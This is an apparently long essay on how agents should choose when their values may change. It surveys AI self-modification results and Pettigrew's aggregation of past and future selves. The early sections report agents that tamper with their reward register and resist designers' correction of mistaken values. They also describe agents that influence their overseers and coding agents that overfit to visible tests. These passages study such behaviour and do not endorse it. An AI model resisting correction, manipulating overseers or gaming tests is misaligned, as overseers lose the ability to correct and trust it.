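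An agent can also disappoint its designers without changing its utility function. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal register that records its wins. If the robot's utility increases with the number in the register, it can raise the number without playing. This doesn't require a change in what it values, so judging actions by its present values doesn't stop it. Everitt and colleagues likewise note that their theorem doesn't rule out an agent tampering with the program that reports its results.

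*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) suggests calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of directly from its observations. An agent that cares about the state of the world then has a reason to keep its observations accurate, because it needs them to know which actions will help. Hibbard demonstrates this with two small worked examples but gives no general proof.

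### Hibbard's assumptions

Hibbard also asked whether an agent with a good utility function might replace it with one that allows self-delusion. His Proposition 4 implies that it won't. In his model, a policy responds to each history by picking both an action and the policy to use next. The optimal policy picks the best available combination of the two after every history. Switching to a different policy could give the agent a higher value only if that policy did better after at least one possible observation, and no policy can.

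The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate and changes its policy only for a strict improvement, because, as Hibbard puts it, there is no point in going to the effort for nothing. It also assumes that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program. If the environment could read the program, someone could reward the agent for having different goals, as in Omohundro's marketer case.

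The most important condition here is that an agent changes itself only if it expects a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues point out that with this rule, Hibbard's result holds even for ignorant agents. Such agents see no benefit in changing themselves, so under the rule they stay as they are. Without it, an ignorant agent that sees no difference between changing and staying the same might make a change that damages it. Everitt and colleagues' theorem for realistic agents does not need the rule.

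Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) restates the result as Proposition 8.1 and adds the assumption that the agent has enough computing power to calculate the values it compares. Real agents have to approximate these values. They also can't work out in advance everything they would conclude with more computing power, because that would require the computing power they lack. Hibbard therefore proposes an agent that learns from its own history how its actions have affected the values it later achieved.

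This agent is supposed to serve human values and to keep up with them as they change, which would give it a reason to make people easier to please. To prevent this, Hibbard proposes scoring the same course of events twice, once by people's values before an action and once by their values afterwards. In the strictest version, if the later values ever give the higher score, the action counts for 0. The pebble pill scores 5 by the earlier values and 100 by the later ones, so this version would rule it out.

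The remedy resembles Dorsey's refusal to count reasons that an act creates, and it has trouble with the same case. Drug C would cure Steven's depression and make him like the cold weather he will have to live in. His life would then score higher by his later values than by his current ones, so under the remedy Drug C would count for 0. Drug W would make him dislike the cold, so it would still count. If the cure itself has equal value by his current and later values, the remedy implies that he should take Drug W, which is the wrong drug.

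An agent's values can also develop without a change to its utility function. Hibbard discusses a proposal by Daniel Dewey for an agent that is unsure which of several utility functions is correct and revises their probabilities as it learns. The probability-weighted average of these functions is a single, fixed utility function. Someone who discovers that she has always cared more about friendship than money may similarly have learned something about her values without changing them.

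### Agents that make small mistakes

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always chooses perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the rest of the model but allows four kinds of imperfection. The agent may choose slightly suboptimal actions, have a slightly wrong utility function, hold slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or discount the future too heavily.

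Suboptimal choice is much the most dangerous. Tětek and colleagues define an ε-optimiser as an agent whose choices have an expected discounted value within ε of the best possible. If it can't modify itself, its loss stays within ε at every later step. If it can, its expected loss from step t onwards may be as large as

min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) )

The loss can grow exponentially until the agent loses all the value it could have had. For example, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, an agent can get a value of at most 10. The possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 1 by step 45 and the full 10 by step 67.

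Because of discounting, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the first step. If that is less than ε, an ε-optimiser may accept a self-modification that causes the loss, even though it will be enormous for the agent's future self at step t. Such an agent could take a slow-acting version of the pebble pill, because the ruin of its later life is discounted to less than ε today.

The other three imperfections also cause losses, but these don't grow over time. An agent whose utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step loses no more than 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 with the same numbers. It still chooses perfectly according to its slightly mistaken values, and those values give it no reason to adopt worse ones. Wrong beliefs can cause larger losses, up to about 1.65 if the probabilities are off by at most 0.01, but this limit doesn't grow over time either.

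These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate this fast. Their model also excludes any outside correction. If the agent discounts because it really cares less about the distant future, it loses almost nothing by its own standards. But if its designers added discounting only to make the calculations manageable, small errors could eventually destroy what they wanted it to protect.

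### Values that resist correction

An agent that judges changes by its present values will protect mistaken values as well as good ones. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if designers misspecify the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. An agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns may modify itself so that it no longer learns. *The Veto Variable* (2026) extends the problem to the people who set and enforce an agent's goals. If they stand between the agent and what it wants, it has a reason to influence them, as it would any other part of its environment.

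*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way around this for "basic" goals, which place no value on their own survival. It proves that any basic goal can be converted into one that accepts updates. Until an update arrives, the agent can act in the world just as it would have with the original goal. The proof assumes that the environment responds to both goals in the same way, except that their chances of survival may differ. An agent can therefore judge by its present values without resisting every change, if its designers give it suitable values to begin with.

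Other recent work concerns changes to how an agent learns. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that keeps editing a program until it passes the visible tests. Each edit seems to improve the program, but may only fit it to those tests. An agent that chooses changes to itself on limited evidence can make the same mistake. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that this matters for human oversight, because an agent may alter itself so much in pursuit of utility that it can no longer learn general lessons from people's corrections. This could happen even if the agent never changes its utility function. Everitt and colleagues take for granted that an agent can foresee the effects of a change, but that may be the harder condition to meet.

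When a person's values change, it is less obvious that the present ones should decide. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models an AI system that serves someone whose preferences, beliefs and emotions may change, partly because of what the system does. Instead of the standard single reward function that scores every step, the model has a family of them, and it is unclear which should score which step. Anyone planning their own life faces the same difficulty.

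### Mangoes and murder

Suppose a woman loves mangoes but knows that in a minute she will develop a deep and permanent aversion to them. If her present utility function highly values having mangoes, and she judges the future by it, she should stock up now, even though she will end up with a kitchen full of fruit that disgusts her. Refusing to count her future values protects her from the pebble pill, but here it makes her act foolishly.

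A defender of present values can reply that we have described her values wrongly. She wants mangoes because she enjoys them, so her desire is conditional on its own persistence, like the diner's desire for dessert. A more accurate utility function would give no value to mangoes she won't enjoy. This explains why she shouldn't stock up on mangoes, but to explain why she should instead buy the fruit she will like, we have to add that she cares now about her later enjoyment.

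But the reply can't be extended to everything she values. If she only wanted her later self to like whatever it had, she could achieve this by making it like pebbles. She would then take the pill, even though she would still be judging by her present values. The reply works for mangoes because hardly anyone cares about them apart from enjoying them, whereas Arneson cares about Sam for more than enjoyment.

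In the online discussion *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function*, one contributor describes a very different change, in which someone will break into your house tonight and rewire your brain to make you intent on mass murder. You would tell someone who could stop you, rather than buy knives today, while you still look sane, to make things easier for your future self. This will frustrate the murderer you are about to become, perhaps far more than a kitchen full of mangoes would frustrate the woman, but that seems to be no reason to help.

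Part of the difference is that murder has victims, so the case might show only that morality can override a person's concern for her future self. To remove the victims, suppose instead that the rewiring will make a novelist want to burn the only copy of her unpublished book. It would be reasonable for her to leave it with a friend tonight, even though her later self will object. The case is less clear than murder, since nobody else may ever care about the book, but it still seems wrong to say that she should help her later self burn it.

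The contributor explains that what matters to you is what you care about now, which may include having your future desires satisfied, but you probably care much more that nobody gets stabbed. The contributor takes the same attitude to future people. If future people wanted only to paint eggs, that would be a little disappointing, but we should still help them do it. We shouldn't help them if they wanted to torture the innocent.

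An agent with no concern for its future desires would treat its later self as an opponent. The discussion gives the example of a paperclip maximiser, which wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and learns that someone will change its utility function in a year or two. If it couldn't prevent the change, it might put its money in an account that its later self could open only by making paperclips, or pay someone to kill that self unless it made enough of them. The contributor who suggests these tactics warns that people who copied them could end up very unhappy once their values had changed.

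An agent can avoid this by including its future desires among the things it now cares about, but that leaves open how much they should count. The contributor who raised the murder case wouldn't let the world be turned into paperclips just because everyone had come to want that, but allows that enough such people might change the answer. If concern for a future desire likewise grows without limit as the desire gets stronger, then a strong enough pill will again be worth taking, and a strong enough urge to kill will be a reason to buy the knives. A full account of how to plan for a changed self must therefore give that self's values some weight, as the mangoes show, but not unlimited weight.

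## Does it help to make the weights sum to one and put all selves on one scale?

Pettigrew's weighted formula seems to give a later self's values some weight without letting them take over. Every self can count, but the weights in each state sum to 1, so no self's weight can grow without limit. The fixed total also stops an agent from preferring a state merely because its weights add up to more. Suppose that every self scores a life with a certain pill at 40. If the weights sum to 1, the combined score is also 40. If they summed to 2 whenever the agent took the pill, the combined score would be 80, and the agent would prefer that life to one without the pill that every self scored at 60.

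Pettigrew calls his proposal the Aggregate Utility Solution. He treats a person's choice as a problem of judgement aggregation, the task of combining several individuals' opinions into one. Climate scientists face such a problem when they pool their forecasts, and so do voters when they elect a government. Here the individuals are one person's past, present and possible future selves.

### What should the selves combine?

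The selves could combine their rankings of the options, their expected utilities, or the probabilities and utilities behind both. Pettigrew rejects rankings because they leave out how strongly each self prefers one option to another. In his illustration, three voters score option A at 10, 4 and 7 and option B at 1, 5 and 3. Three other voters score A at 5, 1 and 6 and B at 4, 10 and 4. Both groups favour A by two votes to one, but A's average score is 7 to B's 3 in the first group and 4 to B's 6 in the second.

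Rankings would have one advantage in the pill example. After either pill, the pebble-carrier prefers its new life to the old one, so a ranking would count its preference equally however strong the pill was. If we also count how strong preferences are, a stronger pill has more influence.

Pettigrew also thinks we should combine people's reasons before their conclusions. He imagines two historians, Khalid and Lana, who each search an archive for one of two documents that would together prove a theory. Each finds a document but thinks the other probably hasn't, so both doubt the theory. Averaging their opinions leaves the theory in doubt, even though their joint evidence proves it. In a decision, the reasons are probabilities and utilities, so he deals with each separately.

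He averages only the utilities. All of a person's selves want accurate beliefs, so none of them can complain if she acts on her best estimate of the facts. But her selves do not share a single aim in what they value, so if she used only her present utilities, she would be ignoring the other selves' concerns rather than correcting their mistakes.

### Two simpler theories

Averaging would be unnecessary if a person's basic values never changed. Pettigrew calls this theory the Unchanging Utility Solution. He accepts it in cases like Erik's, where only the source of a person's enjoyment changes.

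It is harder to say what Aneri would value throughout her career, but the most natural answer is getting whatever she prefers at the time. Each moment would then count according to how well it satisfied the preferences she had at that moment. She would have to join the police if that suited her later preferences even slightly better than conservation work suits her present ones. Pettigrew objects that this theory gives too little weight to what she values now. An agent that followed it would take the pebble pill, as Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent would.

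The pebble-carrier's approval of the change does little to answer this objection. In a later paper on nudges, Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's similar worry that someone may judge a nudge legitimate afterwards only because it changed their values.

According to the One True Utility Solution, a person's values are opinions about what is objectively valuable, so a change of values is a change of mind about a matter of fact. Pettigrew's example is Effie, a twenty-year-old who is considering joining the army. She thinks a soldier's life is worth either 9 or 1, with equal probability, so she scores it 5. By the time she is thirty, she will be 90 per cent confident of one answer or the other and will score it 8.2 or 1.8. She can't tell now which it will be, and the two scores average 5, so her present score already reflects what she expects to learn.

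This theory would give the agent a clear reason to refuse the pebble pill. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes he will be convinced he is floating in outer space, but that gives him no reason to believe it now. Similarly, a pill that made pebbles seem valuable without providing evidence would give the agent no reason to think they were valuable.

Pettigrew rejects the theory because it requires too many objective facts. Most people agree that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But the theory also needs a fact about whether a life spent in nature is better than one spent among books, and by exactly how much. Many people will find this implausible, but rejecting the theory means giving up a simple defence against the pill. He also rejects a theory that defers to people's preferences about their own preferences, since those can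 change too.

### Why take an average?

Pettigrew's argument for averaging starts from what he calls the principle of minimal mutilation: a group's combined attitudes should be no further from its members' attitudes than they have to be. For example, Omar, Pepijn and Quentin assign these utilities to two ways of spending an evening:

| | Cinema | Darts |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 3 | 6 |
| Pepijn | 8 | 9 |
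| Quentin | 6 | 3 |
| First proposal | 6 | 1 |
| Second proposal | 6 | 4 |

The second proposal is closer than the first to all three people's attitudes, so the first departs from them more than it needs to. If we plot each person's two utilities as a point on a graph, the weighted averages fill the triangle between the three points. That triangle contains the second proposal but not the first.

A dominance theorem that goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti extends this to any number of people and outcomes. If a combination is not a weighted average, some alternative is closer to every member of the group. Any alternative to a weighted average, however, is further from at least one member. Given the principle of minimal mutilation, only weighted averages are acceptable.

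The theorem rules out some methods that might otherwise protect the agent, such as taking the median, or middle score. If the present self had more than half the weight, the weighted median of the scores after either pill would be 5, and the agent would refuse both. But suppose a person has three equally weighted selves, and each scores a different hobby at 10 and the other two hobbies at 0. The median score for every hobby is 0, so the person would act as if she cared about none of them. The average gives each hobby about 3.3, which is closer to all three selves' scores.

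The argument depends on measuring distance in the ordinary straight-line way, which squares the differences between two sets of scores, adds the squares and takes the square root. Pettigrew derives this measure from five conditions, the last of which concerns changes that reverse someone's preferences. Suppose Anya scores four games at 10, 7, 4 and 1, while Ben scores them at 8, 4, 6 and 2. They agree that the first game is better than the second and the third better than the fourth. If Anya swaps her first two scores, or her last two, she reverses one of these agreements. Her scores differ by 3 in each pair, and Ben's differ by 4, so the condition requires the two swaps to take her equally far from Ben. Squaring the differences meets this condition, because either swap raises the total from 18 to 42. Adding the sizes of the differences without squaring them does not, because the first swap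 raises the total from 8 to 10 and the second raises it to 12.

This condition is plausible, though preferring a different measure of distance would not be an obvious mistake. A more serious limitation is that the argument doesn't determine the weights. After the stronger pill, the present self scores the pebble-carrier's life at 5 and the later self scores it at 1,000. Every number from 5 to 1,000 is a weighted average of these scores. The argument rules out combined scores below 5 or above 1,000, but the agent's choice depends on whether the score is above or below 60.

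### How strong a pill can the weights resist?

Let α be the weight of the agent's present self, so that its later self has weight 1 − α. Both selves score the unchanged life at 60, so its combined score is 60 whatever the weights. If the later self scores the life after a pill at M, the agent takes the pill when

5α + M(1 − α) > 60

or, rearranging, when α is less than (M − 60)/(M − 5).

| Later self's score after the pill | The agent takes the pill if its present self's weight is below |
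|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.42 |
| 1,000 | about 0.94 |
| 10,000 | about 0.994 |

The present self can block the ordinary pill with well under half the weight, but it needs almost all the weight to block the stronger one. An agent that gives its present self a weight of 0.95 will refuse the stronger pill, but it would take one that scored more than 1,105. For any weight below 1, there is some pill strong enough that the agent would take it. With a weight of exactly 1, the agent judges only by its present values, so the mango lover stocks up on fruit that will disgust her.

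Making the weights sum to one does not protect the agent, because it limits the later self's weight but not its utilities. A self with a twentieth of the weight has as much influence as one with half the weight if its utilities are ten times as large.

Pettigrew's objection to the Unchanging Utility Solution therefore applies to many versions of his own solution. An agent that gave its present and later selves equal weight would score the stronger pill at 502.5 and would have to take it. He can reply that rationality doesn't require equal weights, so an agent may refuse this pill by giving its present self more weight. But the same freedom allows another agent to take it. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, complains that the only rational constraint on the weights is that they sum to one, which doesn't determine whether Fernando should commit his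 pension to charity. It doesn't determine whether the agent should take the pill either.

### Giving every self the same range

A large enough utility can overcome almost any weight, so it matters whether the pebble-carrier's life should score 1,000 on the present self's scale. If the pebble-carrier's unit is a tenth the size of the present self's, the score should be 100, and the threshold falls from 0.94 back to 0.42.

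The zero-one rule can put selves on a common scale by giving each self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. To keep the numbers in the example, we can multiply by 100 and assume that the present self's scores of 60 and 5 already follow the rule. The pebble-carrier wants only to have its pebble, so its life after either pill is its best outcome and scores 100. The threshold is therefore 0.42 however strong the pill. With equal weights, the agent would score each pill at 52.5 and refuse both.

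A simple cap has the same effect here. If no self's scores can exceed 100, the stronger pill's 1,000 becomes 100 and the threshold is again 0.42. But a cap cuts off the top of an existing common scale, while the zero-one rule creates a common scale.

Pettigrew rejects the zero-one rule because it lets imaginary outcomes change the value of real ones. For example, Kimmy keeps imagining better lives. Each new best life gets the top score and lowers the scores of everything else, though nothing in her actual life has become worse. Michael imagines ever more horrible tortures, which raises the score of a lemon ice cream.

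Imagining a better life could also make it harder for the agent to refuse the pill. Suppose its present self thinks of a life twice as good as the best it had previously considered. Its scores would halve, from 60 to 30 for the unchanged life and from 5 to 2.5 for the pebble-carrier's. The pebble-carrier would still score its own life at 100, so the threshold would rise from 0.42 to about 0.72.

The zero-one rule also hides differences in how much selves care. It gives the same range to a self that mildly prefers tea to coffee, and cares about nothing else, as to a self that would be devastated to lose her child. Giving the first self tea would then count for as much as saving the second self's child.

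A cap does not stretch mild preferences in this way, but it ignores all differences above the limit. With a cap of 100, two lives that would otherwise score 150 and 1,000 both score 100. The agent would then give up nothing to turn the first life into the second, even if the second contained far more of what the agent cares about now. The cap reduces the pebble-carrier's influence, but it would equally reduce the influence of a self whose intense desires deserved to count.

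### Matching one self's scale to another's

A better method would compare how strongly different selves actually care. The economist John Harsanyi suggested comparing people by imagining living their lives. Aneri might ask whether she would rather be her friend Ben in one situation or Camille in another, and then which gambles between such lives she would accept. In principle, she could do the same with her own selves. But Pettigrew doubts that people can always empathise well enough with a very different future self, such as the parent they might become. In *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2018) argue that preferences about which person to be in which situation make more sense than critics have supposed, but are still not a promising basis for comparing people's well-being.

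Another approach is to look for things that an agent values just as much after its other values change. The philosopher Jacob Ross proposed a version of this for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. We find two outcomes whose values the theories agree on and use them to line up the scales, much as the freezing and boiling points of water line up Celsius with Fahrenheit. Aneri could perhaps use chocolate and vanilla ice cream, since joining the police won't affect how much she likes either.

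The difficulty is that a complete outcome includes Aneri's career as well as her ice cream, and joining the police changes the value she assigns to every career. Leaving the career unspecified doesn't solve this. If we ignore the small amount the ice cream adds, her present utility for eating chocolate lies between 3 and 5, depending on which job she thinks she will have. Once she is a police officer, she knows her job, and her utility for eating chocolate is about 10. She likes chocolate as much as before, but she now values the outcome in which she eats it more highly.

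Her life is still better with chocolate than with vanilla by the same amount. We can use this fixed interval to match the sizes of the two selves' units, but not to decide where to put the later self's zero. In many group decisions, the position of the zero wouldn't matter. If two friends are choosing a restaurant, adding 20 to all of one friend's utilities raises every restaurant's combined score by the same amount, so the choice doesn't change.

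Where we set a self's zero does matter when the choice affects which selves will exist. With equal weights, the agent scores the ordinary pill at 52.5 and its unchanged life at 60, so it refuses the pill. If we move the pebble-carrier's zero so that all its scores increase by 20, the pill scores 62.5 and the agent takes it. The unchanged life still scores 60 because the pebble-carrier doesn't exist in it.

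Pettigrew's own method, the matching intervals solution, measures how much a self's opinion of an outcome has changed by comparing the change with the gap between its earlier scores for two other outcomes. Suppose Aneri has joined the police and remembers scoring two other careers at 2 and 9. She judges that her opinion of police work has risen by as much as the gap between them, which is 7. She used to score police work at 3, so she now scores it at 10. If she also judges that her opinion of conservation work has fallen by as much as a gap of 4, her score for it drops from 5 to 1. These two new scores fix the zero and the unit of her new scale.

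The method only requires people to compare differences, which they do fairly often. Someone may say that she likes her job far more than she used to, or that she likes a friend a little less. But Aneri has to choose before she becomes a police officer, so she must predict the comparisons she would make later.

The stronger pill is a harder case. For the pebble-carrier's life to go from 5 to 1,000, the change has to equal the gap between two outcomes that the earlier self scored 995 apart. No such pair exists if that self's scale runs only from 0 to 100. Pettigrew also allows comparisons with gaps on the later self's scale, but these would depend on the judgement of someone who wants only a pebble and has to remember how it felt to want other things.

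Pettigrew credits the philosopher R. A. Briggs with questioning whether different selves' utilities can be compared. If they can't, the argument for taking the pill fails, but so does the weighted formula. The mango lover could no longer conclude that her later disgust should outweigh her present craving, and Aneri's scores of 5 and 10 would not help her choose a job.

Rough comparisons are more plausible than complete incomparability, and they may be enough for Aneri. A small error in the scale won't change her choice unless her future self's weight is close to the threshold of 2/7. But if an agent with a present weight of 0.8 can't tell whether the pebble-carrier's life should be scored at 100 or 1,000, it can't tell whether to take the pill.

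### Does the answer depend on how we describe the outcomes?

Matthias Hild found that even on a common scale, averaging utilities separately from probabilities can give a result that depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Pettigrew illustrates this with Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to stay at home or see a film called *Washington*, which may be a biography of the president or a modern political drama. Both score staying at home at 0. Maura would score the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, while Noni would score them the other way round. Each is 75 per cent confident that the film is the one she would like, so each assigns seeing it an expected utility of (0.75 × 3) − (0.25 × 5) = 1.

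If we treat seeing *Washington* as a single outcome, their average utility is 1, so they should go. But they should stay at home if we treat the biography and the drama as separate outcomes, because the average utility of each is then −1.

Pettigrew argues that his own theory has the same problem. In his example, he is deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie. Not adopting her scores 1 at every time. At present, he thinks she is equally likely to be an introvert or an extrovert, and he scores being her parent at 2 either way. His later beliefs and values will depend on the evidence he gets:

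| Time | Belief about Sophie | Score if she is the type he thinks likelier | Score if she is the other type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Equally likely to be either | 2 | 2 |
| In five years | 75 per cent confident of one type | 6 | −10 |
| In ten years, if he keeps to the same type | Certain | 2 | 0 |
| In ten years, if he switches type | 75 per cent confident | 6 | −10 |

The text of the 2018 manuscript swaps some of the 6 and −10 scores, but its diagram and calculation use them as given here.

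At every stage, his expected utility for being Sophie's parent is 2. For example, after five years it is (0.75 × 6) − (0.25 × 10) = 2. If we describe the outcome simply as being her parent, adopting scores 2 against 1, so he should adopt.

The finer description specifies Sophie's type and how his beliefs develop. If he gives the three times equal weight, there are three kinds of case:

- He becomes certain of her actual type. The three scores are 2, 6 and 2, with an average of 10/3.
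- He becomes certain of the wrong type. The scores are 2, −10 and 0, with an average of −8/3.
- He switches type between five and ten years. The scores are 2, 6 and −10 in some order, with an average of −2/3.

In Pettigrew's figures, each kind of case has a total probability of 1/3, so adopting now has an expected score of 0, compared with 1 for the alternative.

These probabilities imply that when he becomes certain of Sophie's type, he is as likely to be wrong as right. But his general analysis assumes that his later beliefs come from updating his present ones on evidence, so he can't now expect to become certain of something false. The first kind of case should have a probability of 2/3, the second 0 and the third 1/3. The expected score is then 20/9 − 2/9 = 2, the same as under the coarse description, and there is no reversal.

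The example does work for someone who expects his later beliefs to be unreliable. He might foresee that he will become sure of his daughter's type from evidence that reveals nothing about it. With the coarse description, his later selves' overconfident beliefs affect the result, because each self uses them to calculate how good it is to be Sophie's parent. With the finer description, only his present beliefs about what she is like affect it.

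Pettigrew replies to Hild that one level of description is privileged. It specifies everything that any of a person's past, present or possible future selves cares about, so any further detail would leave all their utilities unchanged. For someone who cares only about her own pleasure and pain, it would specify only those. This fits his view that we should combine people's reasons before their conclusions. It also seems to give the right result for the overconfident parent. The parent's later selves care what Sophie is actually like, so their mistaken beliefs about her shouldn't make adopting her look better.

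The reply is hard to apply because nobody can list everything that all their possible future selves will care about, and a less detailed description could give the wrong answer without any sign that something was missing. The problem is worse for an agent that can adopt any values. A user of Zinke's preference adjustment machine might come to care desperately whether the number of fish in the Amazon is even, so the description would have to include that too. For such an agent, only a complete description of the world would be certain to be detailed enough.

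The pebble pill doesn't raise this problem, because the agent already knows what it will want and has nothing relevant left to learn. Pettigrew proves that in such cases a more detailed description doesn't change the score. The agent's later self, after the stronger pill, will score life with the pebble at 1,000 however finely the agent describes that life.

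## Should a future self count for less the less it resembles the present one?

Even if every self's utilities share one scale and the weights sum to 1, an agent still has to choose the weights. The simplest option is to give every self the same weight, however distant it is and however much its values have changed. The main alternative is to give a self less weight the less it resembles the present one. Since the pebble-carrier would have very little in common with the agent who took the pill, this looks like a promising way to resist the pill.

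### Equal concern for every time

Sidgwick thought that a rational person should care about the future as much as the present, after allowing for the future's uncertainty. The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended a similar view in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). On his view, if someone will have a reason to speak Italian next month, she has a reason to start learning it now, whether or not she currently feels like it.

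The best argument for equal concern is that the timing of a pleasure or pain doesn't seem to make it better or worse. Pettigrew quotes a version of this argument from Plato's *Protagoras*, where Socrates compares near pleasures to near objects, which look bigger than distant ones of the same size. Preferring one life to another only because the same good things happen sooner seems as arbitrary as paying extra for the £10 note in a friend's left hand when there is another in her right.

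This argument works best for things a person values equally at every time. When her values change, the times differ in more than their dates, and equal concern needs a way to combine her conflicting opinions. Bricker imagines a man who achieves everything he aimed for in his youth, then decides in old age that it was all worthless. He lived prudently according to his youthful preferences but wasted his life according to his later ones. Bricker doesn't think either set of preferences should alone determine how good the life was. He scores a life by averaging the utilities the person assigns to it at every moment between birth and death, which is the weighted formula with equal weights.

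He takes an average rather than a total because a total can be higher just because a life is longer. Suppose a man of fifty has an incurable cancer and can either end his life now or live through one more year of decline. He has always thought that such a year would be worthless, so at every time he scores the shorter life at 101 and the longer one at 100. Adding one score for each year gives the shorter life 50 × 101 = 5,050 and the longer one 51 × 100 = 5,100. The longer life has the higher total even though the man never prefers it, while the shorter life has the higher average, by 101 to 100.

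Averaging over a whole life makes the pebble pill depend on the agent's age. Suppose for simplicity that each year of an eighty-year life is one self, and that all the selves before the pill share the agent's present values. The earlier selves score the pebble-carrier's life at 5, and the later selves score it at 100. The average is above the unchanged life's score of 60 if the earlier selves make up less than 42 per cent of the total. The agent should therefore take the ordinary pill at thirty but refuse it at forty, because by then too few years remain to enjoy the pebble. It should take the stronger pill at any age up to about seventy-five.

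### Can equal weights alienate people from their own decisions?

Pettigrew objects that someone who had to weight all her selves equally might feel alienated from her own decisions. She may share few memories, beliefs or values with the person she will be in fifty years or was twenty years ago. If their wishes counted as much as her own, the right choice might have little to do with anything she cares about. Pettigrew takes this objection from debates about utilitarianism, in which critics such as Bernard Williams complain that the theory requires people to treat their deepest projects as no more important than anybody else's.

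Utilitarians can reply that morality is supposed to take us beyond our own point of view. In Williams's partly fictional story, Paul Gauguin abandons his family to paint in Tahiti, and many readers think it would be self-indulgent of him to complain that staying at home would have alienated him. Pettigrew thinks this reply fails in decision theory, because deciding from one's own point of view is neither confused nor immoral. He concludes only that nobody has to use equal weights, not that using them is irrational.

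Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, holds that prudence is a moral requirement, which would make the utilitarian's reply available here too. The present self has power over later selves only because it comes first, and she argues that this doesn't give it a better claim to live by its own principles. In her view, it must preserve good health, an education, the freedom to think critically and anything else a later self would need to live by whatever principles it turns out to have. It doesn't have to average later selves' wishes with its own. A young athlete, for example, may train for a professional career if she also gets an education that would let her do something else.

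This requires much less of the athlete than equal weights would, so it is less likely to alienate her. But it may not rule out the pebble pill, because Viganò's theory includes no standard for whether a self's principles are worth having. A pebble-carrier who is healthy, educated and free to think can live by its one desire.

### Why connectedness might matter

Parfit agrees that time alone gives us no reason to care less about a future self. But distant selves are usually less connected to us than near ones. Pettigrew thinks favouring the future selves we are most closely connected to is as reasonable as caring more about a close friend than a stranger.

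Pettigrew doubts that much impatience can be explained instead by the risk of dying before a later benefit arrives. Suppose someone values every block of chocolate equally but would rather have one today than two in a week. If the risk of dying were her only reason, she would have to think she had at least a 50 per cent chance of dying within the week.

Bricker came to a similar idea by imagining a "complacency pill" that would make people completely satisfied with their lives whatever happened, much like Zinke's preference adjustment machine. His theory of prudence seems to recommend taking it. He considers giving a say to all the people the agent could have become, since most of them would find a drugged life contemptible. He rejects this because they are "a pretty shabby lot", including someone who made every mistake the agent might have made, and he sees no reason to care what they think.

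Bricker decides instead that a sharp enough break in a person's preferences is as bad as death. He would doubt that the contented person after the pill was him, so taking it would be like suicide, and prudent only if all his other prospects were terrible. He also suspects that some changes fall between survival and death. If so, a full theory of prudence would need to allow for degrees of identity, and weighting future selves by their connectedness to the present one is one way to do this.

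The idea can also excuse recklessness. Parfit describes a boy who starts smoking although he knows that it may cause him great suffering in fifty years. The boy cares little about the old man he will become, and if they are only weakly connected, he seems entitled to his indifference. Parfit answers that we should criticise the boy on moral grounds, as we would if he had harmed someone else, but this criticism depends on treating the old man as if he were another person.

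### Debts to past selves

Pettigrew discusses three ways another self can be connected to the present one. It may have made sacrifices that benefit the present self, it may share memories and beliefs with it, or it may share its values.

Sacrifices matter because they give past selves a claim on the present one. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, practising instead of seeing her friends and studying hard so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago, she lost all interest in music and decided she wanted to study particle physics. Now, on the same day, friends ask her to join their band and a university offers her a place. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base such a decision on what one used to want. Pettigrew disagrees, because Blandine has the university place only thanks to what her past selves gave up.

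He compares her to Roshni, whose late grandmother put aside her own interests to teach her poetry, music and mathematics. The grandmother wanted Roshni to go to university. If Roshni was undecided and this led her to go, nobody would think she had made a mistake.

Not every case of changed values supports Pettigrew's view. Bill has been an atheist all his life and has always wanted to face death without religion, but on his deathbed he wants a priest. Many people feel he shouldn't call one, which might suggest that his past values still count. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values haven't really changed, and that fear is tempting him to act against them. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, who finds God while looking at Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured in a car accident on her way home. Most people would think it fine for Brenda to call a priest, however long she had been an atheist.

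Pettigrew argues that Blandine is obliged to give her past selves some weight, because someone who has justly benefited from another person's sacrifice owes some weight to that person's preferences. The greater the sacrifice, the more weight she owes. An effort doesn't count as a sacrifice if the person making it intended to get something in return. Without this condition, people could do unwanted favours just to put others in their debt.

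This condition causes trouble for Blandine's case, however. If her past selves studied to make sure that she would become a musician, they were making an investment, and she owes them nothing. They made a sacrifice only if they wanted to leave her with a good choice of careers, and she can surely honour that sacrifice by choosing physics. The same is true of Roshni if her grandmother taught her to give her the option of going to university. Pettigrew makes a good case that an agent may give weight to her past selves, but not that she must. Viganò explains that Bykvist would count a past preference only if the present self still has it.

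### Shared memories and shared values

Selves usually share fewer memories and beliefs the further apart they are in time, but the decline isn't steady. People forget scratching their noses within minutes but remember the birth of a child for decades. If an agent's weights for its future selves follow this uneven decline, its preferences can change as time passes and leave it open to exploitation, though Pettigrew denies that this makes the weights irrational.

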